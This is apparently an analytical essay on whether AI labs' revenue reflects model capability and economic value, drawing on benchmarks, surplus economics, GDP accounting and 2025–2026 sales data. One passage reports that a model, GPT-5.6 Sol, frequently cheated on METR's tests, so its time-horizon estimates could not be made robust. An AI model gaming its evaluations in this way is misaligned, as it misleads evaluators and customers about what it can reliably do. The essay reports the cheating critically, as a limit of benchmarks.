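A third group of tests uses tasks from people's jobs. OpenAI's GDPval and Agents' Last Exam choose fields by their share of the economy or from a standard list of occupations. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, consider that a mistake, because AI's impact is uneven and many tasks already aren't worth the price of Fable 5.2. Their test, GDPx, has 206 tasks made with 14 specialist data suppliers, in fields such as chip design, law, finance and biology, where they expect the best models to matter most. GPT-6.2 Astra came first in November 2026, despite being weak at software engineering. The designers chose these fields partly by what buyers might pay for, so GDPx reflects a judgement about the market as well as the models' capability.

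Other evaluators have tested models on their own organisations' work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

OpenAI measured its agents' performance on internal research tasks. The agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models. A model that completes half of the METR tasks that would take a person a working week may therefore reach about the same success rate on a lab's own work only for tasks that would take a few hours.

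METR has also begun to test how much a better model helps the person using it. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. This pilot covered only one task, but its measure of usefulness did not depend on sales, so price and marketing did not affect it.

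### What defenders of revenue reply

Capability tests quickly become too easy for new models. OpenAI's o3 scored 3 percent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025 (Chollet et al., *ARC-AGI-2*, 2025), and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent in November 2026. Scores rose even faster on the next version, ARC-AGI-3. Frontier models scored under 1 percent at its launch in March 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. About six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gave the new model's score as 99.9 percent, along with 98 percent on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath.

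Even these scores depend on how the tester runs the model. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize results in which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard one.

METR ran into the same limit with Mythos 5. Even with 38 of its hardest software tasks, METR couldn't put an upper bound on what the model could do. Evaluators can write harder tasks, but the cost rises with task length, because timing one person on a month-long task means paying for a month of skilled work.

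Developers can also train their models for the tests. Epoch AI acknowledges that this can inflate some models' scores on its index, and it sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do it more aggressively. Epoch runs its own evaluations and uses independent leaderboards, which reduces the effect of selective reporting but not of training for tests.

Models sometimes cheat on the tests. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated so often that its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Metavert notes that METR considered none of these figures robust. A customer who received the same work would eventually find that the software didn't work as intended, and might stop paying.

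The most serious complaint about tests is that they leave out the messy parts of jobs. METR found in 2025 that agents did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when people judged the whole result than under automatic checks.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that, for the same models at 80 percent success, time horizons estimated from test scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed on its own work and 41 times as long as those Google observed on its own. He puts OpenAI's internal horizon at about 12 minutes. Naam discusses several objections to the comparison, including that some of the tasks employees set may be impossible, which would make real work look harder for AI than it is.

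Models are particularly weak at judgment. In its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Newer models such as Opus 5.5 have still improved on such tasks, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar". The weakness may persist because labs can most easily train models on work that a computer can check, which is also the easiest work to test.

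These findings are evidence against simple tests, but they don't show that revenue measures capability better. It took direct tests on real work to reveal the gap. Sales had been growing quickly throughout, because customers will pay for an agent that needs correcting as long as it saves them time.

### Which claims need which evidence

Anyone who wants to know whether a model can do something should test it directly. A model that can break into a company's network matters even if no lab ever sells it. METR judged in June that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, and nobody could have checked that judgment using sales figures. Claims about the pace of progress also need tests, preferably several with different scales, because of the problem Lewis describes.

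Evidence of paid use is needed to show whether firms find AI worth its price. Tests leave out the buyer's costs of fitting a model into its systems and checking the model's work. A forecaster would need both kinds of evidence to show that AI can take over a whole job, such as a junior lawyer's. The tests would have to cover the messy parts of the job, and firms would have to keep paying for the AI after they had stopped hiring people to do the work.

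## The cases that revenue overstates or understates economic value

A firm that keeps paying for AI presumably thinks it is worth the price. Its payments don't show how much more it would have paid, or whether the price covered the lab's costs. Some critics think hype and low prices have raised the labs' sales well above the real benefit. Many economists who study new technologies expect revenue to understate the benefit, because users usually keep most of an invention's value.

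### Value, price and cost

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* defines consumer surplus, economists' usual term for buyers' surplus, as the most a person would pay for a product minus its actual price. Someone who would pay up to $50 a month for a chatbot and pays $20 has a surplus of $30. The AI lab's capture share, the fraction of the value that it receives as revenue, is 20/50, or 40 percent.

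Neither number takes account of what the service costs to supply. Suppose buyers value a service at $1,400 and pay $1,000 for it, and the lab spends $1,500 supplying it:

buyers' surplus = value − price = 1,400 − 1,000 = 400

lab's profit = price − cost = 1,000 − 1,500 = −500

total value = value − cost = 1,400 − 1,500 = −100

The buyers gain $400 because the service is worth that much more to them than they paid. The lab loses $500, so society loses $100 overall. The chips, electricity and labour that went into the service would have been worth $100 more in other uses.

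Now halve the price and keep use the same. Revenue falls to $500, the buyers' surplus rises to $900 and the lab's loss grows to $1,000. Society still loses $100, because the price only moves money between the buyers and the lab. A change in the cost of supply does alter total value, even if revenue stays the same:

| Case | Revenue | Buyers' surplus | Lab's profit | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
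| Original example | $1,000 | $400 | −$500 | −$100 |
| Half the price | $500 | $900 | −$1,000 | −$100 |
| Supply costs only $300 | $1,000 | $400 | $700 | $1,100 |
| Supply costs $300 and the service is free | $0 | $1,400 | −$300 | $1,100 |

In practice a lower price also attracts new users. They add to total value only if the service is worth more to them than it costs to supply.

### The case that revenue overstates value

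The example assumes that buyers know what the service is worth to them. Critics doubt that many companies knew this in early 2026, when "tokenmaxxing", or using as many tokens as possible, became fashionable. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said something was wrong if an engineer paid $500,000 wasn't using $250,000 of tokens, and Meta ran an internal competition that rewarded token use. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the trend raised revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic and then fizzled.

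Amazon employees gave AI throwaway tasks to climb an internal ranking of token use, and the company shut the ranking down, according to Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026). The employees did not pay for the tokens they used, so the spending is weak evidence of what the tokens were worth to the company.

Some ordinary spending also brought disappointing results. Uber spent its annual Claude Code budget in four months and then capped employees' use. One of its executives saw no clear link between token use and more useful features for customers. The consultancy Bain surveyed 951 large companies and found that savings from AI fell well short of projections, though most planned to spend more. They may be right to keep experimenting, but their spending reflects their hopes for AI as well as its results so far.

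Large technology sales have produced disappointing results before. *Three theses on AI value capture*, by Garicano and Saa-Requejo, gives the example of the $27 billion that the United States spent, starting in 2009, to digitise hospital records. More than a decade later, doctors were spending about half their day completing those records.

Evidence also suggests that waste made up only a small part of the labs' sales. *TokenBudgeting* (Huang, Brookhart and Patel, 2026) drew on conversations with more than 50 business customers and concluded that the stories about Meta and Uber were overstated and came from poor incentives not found elsewhere. Token budgets had become normal by June, yet Anthropic's revenue rose 47 percent between the second and third quarters. If most of its sales had been waste, tighter budgets should have reduced them.

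AI spending can fall even as usage rises if prices drop fast enough. The heaviest-spending 1 percent of businesses cut their AI spending per employee by nearly 10 percent in August, according to data from the payments company Ramp reported in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026). But from the start of that month, the average price businesses paid per token fell 22 percent at Anthropic and 38 percent at OpenAI. The heaviest spenders therefore probably bought more tokens, though partly from cheaper models.

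A second argument that revenue overstates value is that AI sales displace other sales. If a firm cancels a $100 software subscription and spends $100 on an AI tool that does the same job, the lab gains $100 of revenue and the firm is no better off. YipitData's *Is AI Replacing SaaS?* reports that mid-sized companies that adopted AI early cut their allocation for project management software by about 50 percent in the year to December 2025, while similar companies cut theirs by about 20 percent. However, Liu's *AI Early Adopter Series* found that the 100 most AI-intensive companies in YipitData's data were not generally replacing other software with AI, though they had become more reluctant to increase their spending on other software. Displacement may therefore be large for a few products and small for software as a whole.

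Revenue can also understate economic value when an AI tool displaces a more expensive product. If a lab's $30-a-month tool completely replaces a firm's $100-a-month subscription, the firm saves $70 a month, but the lab's monthly revenue rises by only $30.

Critics also argue that prices have been too low to cover costs. *Portents Of Doom* (2026), a blog post, argues that AI companies inflated demand with massive subsidies they can no longer afford. The journalist David Dayen describes the move from flat subscriptions to charging businesses by the token as a familiar technique of hooking users and then raising the price. In the example above, the service costs $1,500 to provide but is worth only $1,400 to buyers, so without the subsidy they would stop buying and all $1,000 of revenue would disappear. Anthropic's operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 suggests that not all paid use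 is sold at such a loss.

Some costs of using AI don't appear in the lab's accounts. The economist Servaas Storm argues that people have to supervise AI tools and deal with their errors, security risks and brittle code. A buyer who counts the hours saved now but not the repairs needed later will overvalue the tool. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has warned that customers hand over their proprietary data on top of paying for tokens, though he was promoting Microsoft's own approach at the time.

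AI use may also harm other people. In the model in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026), a flood of AI-generated content makes good material harder to find. If this effect is strong enough, cheaper AI makes society worse off even though prices fall. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) models a different harm, in which each person gains from using AI but the text it produces degrades the data that later models learn from. Both results are theoretical, so they show how AI sales could rise while welfare falls, not that this has happened.

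### The case that revenue understates value

Revenue can understate economic value because buyers pay the market price even when they would be willing to pay more. A programmer might pay $20 a month for an AI subscription that she would pay $500 to keep. Revenue leaves out this difference, called consumer surplus. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) uses surveys to estimate US users' surplus at $172 billion a year, compared with about $14 billion of consumer revenue worldwide.

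Revenue understates the economic value of AI because many users pay nothing. A student who uses free ChatGPT to understand a chemistry problem may gain a lot from it, but OpenAI earns no revenue from her unless it shows her an advertisement. Revenue also leaves out the benefit to firms that use free open-weight models.

Competition could keep the labs' share of the value small even among paying customers. Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that labs lack the network effects that protect companies like Facebook, whose users stay because their friends are there. A business that reaches a model through software can switch to another by changing a setting. Cheap alternatives also limit what labs can charge. When Garicano and Saa-Requejo compared prices, the most used Chinese model, MiniMax M2.5, cost $1.15 per million output tokens, while Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25.

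Developers seem to switch between models easily. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) used data from OpenRouter, a service that gives apps access to many companies' models. Users of the same app often used a mix of models, and demand for an improved model settled within a few weeks of its release. According to the paper, competition would push prices down to the cost of supplying one more request if models are interchangeable, but if customers prefer particular models, their makers can keep charging more.

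In September 2026 the market was between the two. Businesses on Ramp paid an average of 90 cents per million tokens for Anthropic's models and 48 cents for OpenAI's. Ramp's chief economist told Roytburg that Anthropic "probably has some pricing power" but that its advantage was shrinking.

An inventor can create enormous value and still struggle to make money. The British company EMI invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s, and its chief engineer won a Nobel Prize in 1979. Hospitals and patients benefited from the scanner, but by 1980 EMI needed rescuing because it had spent all its revenue from the invention on staying ahead of competitors.

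Users don't necessarily receive all the value that AI labs fail to capture. Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect much of it to go to chip suppliers such as Nvidia and TSMC, which have few competitors, and to firms that reorganise their work around AI. They also think a better model adds little value in most applications. For example, a tax authority could already use AI to flag suspicious returns, but officials must still justify each decision legally and deal with appeals.

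### How much innovators capture

The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the US nonfarm economy captured about 2.2 percent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. This is the best-known estimate of how much innovators keep. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005) extended the analysis to major industries and again found that innovators keep only a minuscule fraction of the value.

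Nordhaus treated an innovation as a fall in the cost of producing something. The innovator can keep part of the saving as extra profit, while the rest reaches customers through lower prices. He estimated from data on profits and productivity that innovators at first keep about 7 percent of the saving. He judged that this profit then shrinks by about 20 percent a year as competitors copy the innovation, while the benefit to society continues.

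To compare the two over an innovation's whole life, future benefits have to be discounted, or counted for less than present ones. If the saving lasts indefinitely, a discount rate of 9 percent, chosen here for illustration, gives almost exactly his result:

innovator's share = initial share × discount rate / (discount rate + rate of shrinkage) = 7% × 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.20) ≈ 2.2%

Nordhaus's 2.2 percent is profit above a normal return on capital, as a share of the value left after costs, so dividing a lab's revenue by it would not give the value of AI. Suppose buyers value a service at $1,400 and pay $1,000, and supplying it costs $970, including a normal return. The lab's revenue is 71 percent of the value to buyers, but its extra profit is $30 out of a net gain of $430, or 7 percent. Dividing the $1,000 of revenue by 2.2 percent would put the value at about $45,000 instead of $1,400. Making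 the same mistake with the two labs' combined run rate of $131 billion would give nearly $6 trillion a year.

The percentage may not apply to AI either. It averages very different innovations over half a century, and some innovators captured a far larger share than others. Labs might capture more if customers' use helped them improve their models faster than competitors could, as Google's lead in searches once helped it improve its search engine. They might capture less if open-weight models stay close behind the best ones. A lab that loses money overall captures no extra profit. The finding that most of the benefit goes to people other than the innovators seems more likely to hold for AI than the exact percentage.

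### How an AI sale enters GDP

Gross domestic product (GDP) measures the market value of a country's output, so it doesn't count buyers' surplus. Statisticians can calculate GDP from final spending or from each producer's value added:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

value added = sales − inputs bought from other firms

A US household's $20 subscription to an American lab's chatbot counts as consumption in US GDP. If a customer in Germany buys the same subscription, it counts as a US export and a German import. In both cases, imported goods and services used to supply the subscription reduce its contribution to US GDP.

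A sale to another American business usually works differently. In an example from Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025), in *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence*, a software company pays $25 for three months' use of an AI coding tool. It uses the tool to write a program that it sells to another business for $100:

| Company | Sales | Inputs bought | Value added |
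|---|---|---|---|
| AI provider | $25 | $0 | $25 |
| Software company | $100 | $25 | $75 |
| Total | $125 | $25 | $100 |

If a company spends $25 on AI to make a program that it sells for $100, GDP counts only the $100, as investment, because the program's price already includes the cost of the AI. Adding the AI provider's revenue to GDP would count the $25 twice.

Even the $25 of value added doesn't show how much AI raised GDP. If the software company would otherwise have written the same program with its own staff, total output is unchanged unless those people now produce something else. If the tool helps the company write twice as many programs, GDP could rise by much more than $25. Highfill and colleagues at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) note that such gains should appear in the software company's own surplus, where statisticians can't separate them from its other earnings.

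In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) note that most AI production drops out of final GDP because it is an input to other goods. This is one reason AI is hard to find in official statistics. They propose separate accounts that treat AI as an economy trading with the human one. Highfill and colleagues point out that the official accounts have no product category only for AI, although they are detailed enough to track three types of powered circular saw blades for woodworking.

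Sales can differ greatly from recorded GDP. Slashdot's *AI's Economic Boost Isn't Showing Up in US GDP, Goldman Says* gives Goldman Sachs estimates from September 2025. Revenue at US companies providing AI infrastructure had risen by $400 billion since 2022, but the bank calculated that AI had raised real US economic activity by only about $160 billion, of which official GDP had recorded $45 billion.

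Revenue also understates the value of free services. Nakamura, Samuels and Soloveichik (2026), in *The Progression of “Free” Digital Content to AI*, propose counting these services as barter, in which users provide attention or personal data in return. A household's free chatbot use would then add to GDP, but a firm's would not, because it would count as an input to whatever the firm sells. Their method values the service at its cost of production, so it still doesn't measure the surplus of someone who would have paid far more.

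GDP can also rise when a sale destroys value. In the example where supply costs $1,500, a sale to households would add $1,000 to consumption, even though the resources would have been worth more elsewhere.

### Evidence that would separate the two views

The most direct test of whether subsidized revenue reflects economic value is whether customers stay when prices rise to cover costs. In 2026 GitHub moved Copilot, its coding assistant, to usage-based billing, which shocked some heavy users. If most of them kept using it at a price that covered its full cost, that would be strong evidence that it was worth supplying. If they left without switching to a cheaper competitor, the earlier revenue probably depended on the subsidy.

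Companies could also give AI to randomly chosen teams and compare their finished work with that of other teams, counting the time spent supervising the AI and fixing its work later. A gain worth less than the AI bill would support critics who say revenue overstates economic value, while a gain worth several times the bill would mean the buyer was keeping most of the value. Tracking the companies' other spending would show whether AI was adding to their output or replacing something they already bought.

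Researchers can estimate what AI is worth to free users by measuring how much money they would accept to give up access, ideally in an experiment that actually pays them and cuts them off. Revenue could overstate value for corporate customers, as when an engineer uses tokens to climb a company ranking, and still understate it for households, as when a student uses a free chatbot.

Falling prices are informative only when compared with the labs' costs. If costs fall as fast as prices, competing labs are passing the savings on to buyers, and revenue could shrink while total value grows. If only prices fall, buyers still gain, but at investors' expense.

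## Whether revenue has moved with capability

If buyers respond to better models, a lab's sales should grow faster in the months after a big release. A few releases since 2022 have been big enough to check this and have good enough revenue figures from around the same time.

### ChatGPT and GPT-4

OpenAI launched ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, at the end of November 2022 and released GPT-4 the following March. GPT-4 was a large improvement, scoring 24 on a 100-point index that Artificial Analysis built from eight tests, compared with 8 for GPT-3.5 (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*).

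OpenAI's revenue rose from $28 million in 2022 to an annual run rate of $1.6 billion to $2 billion at the end of 2023, depending on the press report. Epoch AI's *OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025) puts the growth rate from March to December 2023 at 13.8 times a year (90 percent interval 9.5 to 20), or about ninefold over those ten months. The rate then dropped to 3.2 times a year and stayed near that level until at least August 2025.

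Revenue followed capability with little delay here, but access and pricing changed too. Developers could already buy access to models much like GPT-3.5 months before ChatGPT, and few people outside the field had noticed. ChatGPT put such a model on a free web page that anyone could use. OpenAI began charging for a premium version in February 2023, so part of the growth came from selling to the public for the first time. All this happened within about four months, and the revenue figures don't show how much each change contributed.

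Revenue growth slowed at the end of 2023, while GPT-4 was still the best model available. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls GPT-4's run at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index a record. A slowdown would be expected if capability had stayed fixed and the market it had opened was starting to fill.

OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, appeared in late 2024 and raised the top score on the Artificial Analysis index by about as much as GPT-4 had, according to Demirer and colleagues. But OpenAI's revenue kept roughly tripling each year. Epoch AI's method allowed for only one change in the growth rate, so it may have missed a small one, but nothing like the growth of 2023 happened again. OpenAI was much larger by then, and tripling already meant billions of dollars in new sales. Even so, two similar gains on the index had very different effects on revenue growth.

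### Coding agents

Anthropic released Claude Code in May 2025 and a much more dependable model to run it, Claude Opus 4.5, in late November. The company's quarterly sales cover the whole episode:

| Quarter | Anthropic's sales ($ billion) | Multiple of previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| First, 2025 | 0.38 | – |
| Second, 2025 | 0.79 | 2.1 |
| Third, 2025 | 1.38 | 1.7 |
| Fourth, 2025 | 2.04 | 1.5 |
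| First, 2026 | 4.73 | 2.3 |
| Second, 2026 | 11.56 | 2.4 |
| Third, 2026 | 16.96 | 1.5 |

Revenue growth slowed through the second half of 2025, although Claude Code was selling well. Growth jumped in the first full quarter after Opus 4.5 was released, stayed high for another quarter and then fell back.

Epoch AI had found weak signs of the 2025 slowdown. Steady tenfold annual growth fitted Anthropic's run rate well, but growth that slowed to sevenfold in July 2025 fitted somewhat better. Epoch AI extended the steady trend and projected that Anthropic would catch OpenAI in August 2026, at about $43 billion each. Press reports suggested that Anthropic expected to grow fourfold or less in 2026. In August, OpenAI's run rate was just over $40 billion, close to the projection, but Anthropic's had already reached $65 billion by the end of July, a surge that neither Epoch AI nor Anthropic had expected.

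In *Claude Code is the Inflection Point*, published in early February by the research firm SemiAnalysis, O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos (2026) credited Opus 4.5 and argued that the quality of AI coding had crossed a critical threshold. They suggested that a model that can handle half-hour tasks can finish snippets of code, while one that can handle tasks of nearly five hours, roughly METR's estimate for Opus 4.5, can reorganise a whole module. They also reported that Claude Code was writing 4 percent of public code changes on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code, and expected its share to exceed 20 percent by the end of the year. SemiAnalysis's prediction of exceptional revenue growth came true, though the firm was not a neutral observer, since it sells forecasts of Anthropic's finances and its own analysts use Claude Code.

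Sales responded quickly to Opus 4.5. One month after its release, Anthropic's run rate was about $9 billion, and three months later it was more than $27 billion.

Other things besides the model changed in those months. In January, Anthropic launched Cowork, which applies the same kind of agent to spreadsheets, reports and other office work. In February it released Opus 4.6, an even better model. Some companies were encouraging staff to use as many tokens as possible. O'Laughlin and colleagues also expected computing power to limit Anthropic's growth, so the timing of its sales may have depended partly on when new data centres opened.

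Demand for AI coding had also been growing. *State of AI* (2026) examined 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter and found that programming grew from about 11 percent of tokens in early 2025 to more than half late in the year. Anthropic received more than 60 percent of programming spending for most of that time, but its share first fell below 60 percent in the week of 17 November, just before Opus 4.5 came out. A growing market could therefore explain some of Anthropic's surge, although its share of that market was falling slightly when the surge began.

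This is the clearest case of revenue following a gain in capability. Growth had been slowing before a better model came out, and sales then more than doubled in each of two successive quarters. The figures don't show how much revenue the model would have generated without the tools built around it.

### OpenAI's autumn of 2026

OpenAI's revenue run rate rose in the summer of 2026, according to Financial Times figures cited by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*. After a slow start to the year, the launch of GPT-5.6 in July helped raise the run rate by 35 percent in under two months, to more than $40 billion. GPT-6 Astra followed in early September, and by the end of that month the run rate was about $50 billion.

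OpenAI's revenue then stopped growing, even as GPT-6.2 Astra got a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. At the end of November revenue was still about $50 billion, roughly 20 percent below OpenAI's internal target, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. That implies a target of a little over $62 billion.

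The Journal's sources partly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2. But according to Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, the model was released on 17 November, so its reception can't have held back sales during the first 47 of the 61 days in October and November. It could explain why growth didn't resume in late November. It could also explain more of the missed target if OpenAI had counted on a launch as successful as GPT-5.6's.

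The complaints were serious. Theo Browne, a developer with a large following, asked GPT-6.2 Astra to make a new level for the video game *Outer Wilds*. After about two hours, it stopped to ask him which file contained a video that an internal process had saved, according to *GPT-6.2“拉”了，一个神鬼二象性的模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网). Browne also found the model's explanations hard to follow. *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), from another Chinese site, GeekPark (极客公园), reports that the entrepreneur Matt Shumer called the model basically unusable. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who is usually patient with new models, found it unstable and odd, and saw no clear improvement over its predecessor.

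The reviews also included some praise. Browne was impressed by how well the model operated a computer. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* that OpenAI believes some reviewers missed last-minute improvements, but accepts that the experience of using the model could be better. A few prominent testers are also a poor sample of OpenAI's customers, most of whom never write reviews.

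Another explanation is that the record-breaking tests measured the wrong things. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games. It doesn't test for the faults that annoyed the testers, which were unclear explanations and not stopping to ask for help when needed. A test closer to what buyers want did show the problem. On Artificial Analysis's index for coding agents, as reported by Huxiu, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 53, the same as GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper everyday model, scored three points below its predecessor. The new models improved at science and office work, but a firm that mainly wanted a coding agent had little reason to spend more.

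Competition fits the timing better than the complaints do. Anthropic's run rate rose from $65 billion at the end of July to $81 billion at the end of October, and Browne still preferred its Opus 5.5 for coding. Google's Neon model has been taking market share on OpenRouter, but it came out in late November, too late to explain October.

OpenAI's own cheaper models may also have held revenue down. Keverenge notes that since September the company had focused on offering nearly flagship quality at a fraction of the cost. GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's overall score on Artificial Analysis's tests at about 15 percent of the cost per task. A customer who switched from Astra to Sol and did the same amount of work would pay OpenAI far less.

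OpenAI replied to the reports that its enterprise run rate had doubled in the third quarter and that its advertising business was growing rapidly. The doubling came before growth stopped, so it doesn't contradict the reports, and it makes the slowdown that followed look sharper. Business customers supplied just over half of OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter. If they accounted for $25 billion of the run rate at the end of September, the same pace would have taken them to almost $40 billion by the end of November. For the total to stay at $50 billion, everything else would have had to fall from $25 billion to about $10 billion. It is much more likely that business spending slowed sharply. 박 (2026), in *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*, a Korean account of the Journal's report, says that both individuals and companies had increased their spending less than OpenAI expected. It puts advertising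 at $3 billion a year, too little to make up the difference.

The revenue figure is uncertain. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its run rate. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, describes the run rate as a mix of subscription income and a projection from recent usage. Rounding both figures to "about $50 billion" could conceal a change of a billion or two, but not a shortfall of $12 billion.

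Two months may be too short for sales to respond to the autumn's releases. Anthropic's revenue surge took up to four months to show fully after Opus 4.5. Still, OpenAI's technical progress was not visible in its October and November revenue.

### One company and the whole industry

OpenAI's flat sales might only mean that customers were moving to Anthropic. Such switching wouldn't change the two labs' combined run rate, but growth in that total also slowed in the autumn. If Anthropic grew at an even pace between July and October, it added about $6 billion to its run rate in October while OpenAI added nothing. Their combined run rate would have risen from about $125 billion to $131 billion, or just under 5 percent in a month. At that pace it would grow about 1.7-fold in a year, whereas it had grown 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026. Customers moving to Google or to open-weight models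 could explain some of the slowdown.

A wider total would settle this, but the best available one stops too early. In Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*, Azeem Azhar of Exponential View puts the industry's revenue at $110 billion over the twelve months to June 2026. He was surprised that it was growing about as fast that summer as in December 2025. His total also includes the labs' payments to cloud companies for training capacity. Investors fund much of this spending, so the total can grow without customers buying more AI. It can also grow because more people are starting to use existing models.

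### Ranking the labs by revenue and capability

In mid-November 2026, ranking by revenue matched ranking by capability, as far as anyone could compare them. The scores below come from Artificial Analysis's overall index, as reported by 极客公园. Demirer and colleagues used an older version of the index, so these scores aren't comparable with those for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

| Lab | Best model | Score | Cost per task | Latest run rate |
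|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fable 5.2 | 65 | $26.54 | $81 billion (gross) |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | $4 | $50 billion (mostly net) |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | – | Not published |

Only two of these labs have both a revenue figure and a capability score, so the two rankings had an even chance of matching by luck. They did not match earlier in the autumn, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the Epoch Capabilities Index but Anthropic had much higher revenue.

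The size of the gap is also of little use to a forecaster. Anthropic's revenue was 62 percent higher than OpenAI's, while its best model scored three points higher. If OpenAI had counted its sales gross, as it did for investors in September, the revenue gap would have been about 16 percent. Labs some way behind the leaders seem to miss out on most of the market. You and Bye found no other dedicated model developer with revenue above $1 billion a year, though several of these companies also give their models away.

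A lab's most capable model does not necessarily bring in the most revenue. Willison reproduces Ramp's figures on how its business customers divided their spending on Anthropic's models in July 2026. Opus 4.8 accounted for 28 percent, and Fable 5, which is more capable and more expensive, accounted for 8 percent. Most of these customers apparently found a cheaper model good enough for most of their work.

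### Studies of model quality and demand

Demirer and colleagues conducted the most detailed study of how buyers respond when models improve. They combined daily data on the use of hundreds of models on OpenRouter during 2025 with records of business use on Microsoft's Azure cloud from July 2023 to June 2025. They then matched the models to their scores on Artificial Analysis's index.

More capable models cost more. Across 152 models, each additional point on the capability index was associated with a price about 3.9 percent higher, and ten points with a price nearly 50 percent higher. But capability alone explained only 10 percent of the variation in prices (on a logarithmic scale). Whether a model was open-weight mattered far more. At the same score, open-weight models were about 87 percent cheaper, yet they never came close to dominating the market. Buyers either valued something the index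 didn't measure, such as reliability or support, or distrusted the cheaper models.

Buyers moved towards better models in 2025. The median token on OpenRouter came from a model scoring 30 in January and 44 by the end of the year. But most use remained well below the frontier. In December, 90 percent of tokens came from models scoring about 60 or less, while the best model scored over 70. Programmers used the most capable models, with an average score of 51, and people translating text used the least capable, with an average of 32. A better model may therefore raise spending on coding while barely changing spending on translation.

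The study also looked for jumps in total use after major releases and found only one that stood out from the general rise, after xAI released Grok Code Fast 1. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, so Anthropic gained little extra business on the platform from the better model. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was fast and cheap but not among the most capable models, and it seemed to bring in new use without displacing its rivals.

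Test scores were also a poor guide to which model developers chose for coding. *Demand for LLMs*, an earlier version of this research, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 60.4 percent on a coding test without its reasoning mode, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 72.9 percent. Developers still used Claude more, even though its input price was more than twice as high. However, Google was limiting how much developers could use Gemini at the time.

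These findings describe tokens and prices on platforms for developers and businesses. They exclude ChatGPT subscriptions, and OpenRouter attracts many start-ups and programmers. New releases also came with publicity and price changes, so even a clear jump in use would not have proved that capability caused it.

### Smooth growth or jumps

A simple theory can explain why some improvements sell and others don't. One version of the demand model in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) gives each potential customer a minimum quality and assumes that they buy only if the model reaches it:

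share of customers who buy = share whose minimum is at or below the model's quality

If the minimum capability that customers require is spread out evenly, sales rise smoothly as models improve. If many customers have nearly the same minimum, sales barely move until a model reaches it and then jump.

Long tasks are likely to produce such clusters because one mistake can spoil the whole job. If a job has 20 steps and the model must get every one right, a model that is 90 percent reliable at each step finishes the job 12 percent of the time. At 95 percent it finishes 36 percent of the time, and at 99 percent, 82 percent. An agent that fails most of the time may not be worth using, while one that succeeds four times in five can save a programmer hours. A modest gain in reliability per step can therefore create a market, and many programming teams might find agents worth using at about the same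 time.

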